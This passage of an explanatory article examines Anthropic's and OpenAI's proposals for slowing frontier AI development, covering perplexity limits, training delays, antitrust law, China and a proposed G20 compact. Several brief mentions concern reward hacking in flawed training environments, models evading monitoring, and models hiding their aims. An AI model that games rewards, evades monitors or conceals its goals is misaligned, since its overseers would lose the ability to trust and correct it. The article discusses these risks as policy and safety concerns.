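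| | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Several things, including a finished model's abilities and how much AI speeds up AI research | Mainly perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text |
| Condition for going further | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Proof of enough safeguards, starting with people's ability to monitor models |
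| Who checks | A federal agency or licensed auditor, plus embedded evaluators | Not stated |
| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | The government could block its models | Not stated |

Both companies also described delays of their own. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work, and was not reacting to an incident. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Deutscher adds that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety.

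Deutscher says OpenAI took a similar step with its next flagship model. This may be the September pause, which came "at a real competitive cost," according to OpenAI's post.

### What a delay costs

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table shows how a company's lead changes if it waits and its rivals don't. The last column gives the worst case for the 14-day wait, in which it delays each of the next four models by a further two weeks.

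| Lead at the start | After a six-week delay | After four more models |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (13 weeks) | 7 weeks ahead | 1 week behind |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 20 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead |

The wait probably sets Anthropic back by less than this, since it can sell a new model during those two weeks and continue its research with older ones. But a company with a three-month lead can absorb one delay of this size and not much more, while a company with a six-month lead could absorb three and still be ahead. If every company waited six weeks, their leads would stay the same.

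A delay also means giving up more progress when AI is improving quickly. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier, as METR estimated, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have then. Safety researchers still get only six weeks, although AI may be speeding up their work too.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's yardstick comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about text it has not seen before. Suppose the text is two tokens long, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by this number, or 4, which means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing between four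 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, and lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019 and now measures it on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. The figures in the table come from that source and from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The middle column is calculated from these figures, assuming natural logarithms.

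| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Not reported yet; OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" |

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one process, learning to predict, so tracking that process is the key to understanding progress. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review. He wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not to cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone.

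*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that perplexity has remained a useful yardstick while models have outgrown many tests. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred it to a limit on computing power, because much of the recent speedup seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A company that found a better training method could build a much stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the model's perplexity would fall.

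### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first problem is that a limit on loss misses reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the index of general ability that Anthropic uses. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, says that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first.

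OpenAI's own graph shows the same problem. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Someone watching only loss would have concluded that OpenAI had nearly stopped improving its models.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse but the finished model was just as capable, with almost no downside for the company.

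Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, much as a limit on launchers encouraged the superpowers to add warheads. Kaplan thinks this shift could be more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for doing something its makers didn't want. Anthropic has its models practice on thousands of simulated tasks, called training environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

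Comparing companies would also be difficult. Each measures loss on its own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than another's. A shared set of test data would help, but it would have to stay secret from every company that might train on it. Embedded evaluators could hold that data and run the test. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show where to set the limit because, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

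Perplexity can still be useful despite these problems. Kaplan wants to track it alongside a finished model's general ability, the model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had also proposed reporting how well people oversee agents and how a company divides its computing power. A company can easily make one number look better, but would find it much harder to disguise several at once.

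### Whether competitors may agree

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If the heads of OpenAI and Google privately agreed to hold back their next models for three months, prosecutors could treat the agreement like any other deal to limit supply. Safety would be a weak defense. In 1978 a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense.

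Courts have reason to be wary of agreements to slow down, because companies can also agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled that year.

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They are probably both right. Any company can delay its own model or let in evaluators without asking its rivals. It can also publish a limit and invite others to adopt it, which is close to what Pachocki proposes. If the companies discussed the limit in private first, though, prosecutors might call it an agreement. Companies can also lobby together for a law that binds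 them all.

The government could remove most of the legal risk. Under the Defense Production Act, it can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give those that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. It used this power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. But an administration that does not want to slow AI development is unlikely to sponsor an agreement to do so.

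### China

Trump's stated reason for not slowing down is that America leads China "by a lot" and should keep it that way. America's lead in computing power is large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). But America's best models on public sale were only about three months ahead of China's in early December, so a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

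Those who want to wait for China to agree first can point to that narrow gap. If AI is about to start improving itself rapidly, a small lead could soon become decisive, and a Chinese company that took the lead would not be bound by any American agreement. The United States also has no way to check what Chinese developers are doing.

However, if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they have few chips and may depend partly on copying American models. Amodei would also keep export controls, which limit the chips China can buy. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. This argument is stronger for a delay of weeks than for a delay of a year, which would be several times longer than the American lead in models.

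The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. During a state visit in September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers, and the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline can precede an agreement to limit AI, though it sets no limits itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up theirs in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit long-range missiles.

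Amodei thinks the easiest next agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting both countries to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI self-improvement would be harder still. He compares a speed limit to the missile treaties, which reduced the possible destruction while leaving each side its deterrent. The comparison gives some reason to think both countries would want a limit, but less reason to think they could verify one. Satellites could be used to check missile numbers, but nobody has an equivalent way to see what a data center is training.

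### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants more countries to join an agreement on AI. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

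The compact would not set a speed limit, at least as Burnham has described it. It could still prepare for one, since governments that disclose incidents and allow independent checks would have some of the means to verify a limit later. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the compact before signing it, and G20 statements don't bind anyone. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so if the talks drag on, Britain may have neither for some time.

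### Too convenient or too little

Some critics think a slowdown would suit the companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei suggested slowing it, and was about to sell shares to the public. A limit that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader most. Karpf accepts that competition is driving a dangerous race, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

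The suspicion that these companies only want to freeze their lead is fair, but it doesn't explain everything they did. OpenAI gave its competitors useful information when it published its perplexity figures. Anthropic delayed its next model without any promise that others would do the same, although it had told investors that it would not slow down alone. A company with only that aim would have waited for the others to sign. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, since Anthropic's shares were still well above their offer price four days after it was announced.

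Other critics think the proposals do far too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of what Amodei wants from Congress, including his demand that a federal law leave states free to go further. But Mowshowitz rejects the premise that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of superintelligence acceptable. If even the safest company's standards are "woefully inadequate," persuading other companies to copy them would achieve little. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that the September measures address the danger Amodei describes.

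By Amodei's standard, the delays so far are small. He wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, and six weeks is less than an eighth of a year. The 14-day wait also restricts only one use of a new model, though it is the use that worries him most. Anthropic calls the wait experimental and presents it as a first step. Two weeks might be long enough to catch an obvious problem before a flawed model helps train its successor, but it is much too short to find out whether a model is hiding its aims.

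The two criticisms have a common cause. A company can agree to almost any limit that doesn't require it to give up much, so the limits that are easiest to agree on will tend to have the least effect.

### What the companies have done since

Customers have seen little sign of a slowdown. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. By the end of November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were also on sale. In September, Musk had endorsed slowing down, but on November 10 he predicted that his company's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

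OpenAI paused its training twice, which is more than any frontier company had done before. But it still lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, and Pachocki thinks there could be an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. An automated researcher might help solve alignment, as OpenAI hopes, but it could also cause the rapid self-improvement that a speed limit is supposed to prevent.

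These releases don't prove that the promises were empty. Companies were already working on some of the models when Amodei published his essay, and he had written that progress would still seem fast. Anthropic's delay affects a model it has not yet released. A better test will be whether the next generation arrives later than the companies had planned, but outsiders can't check that from a release date. Only Anthropic will know when it originally meant to start pretraining its next model, unless it shows the schedule to the evaluators now working in its offices.
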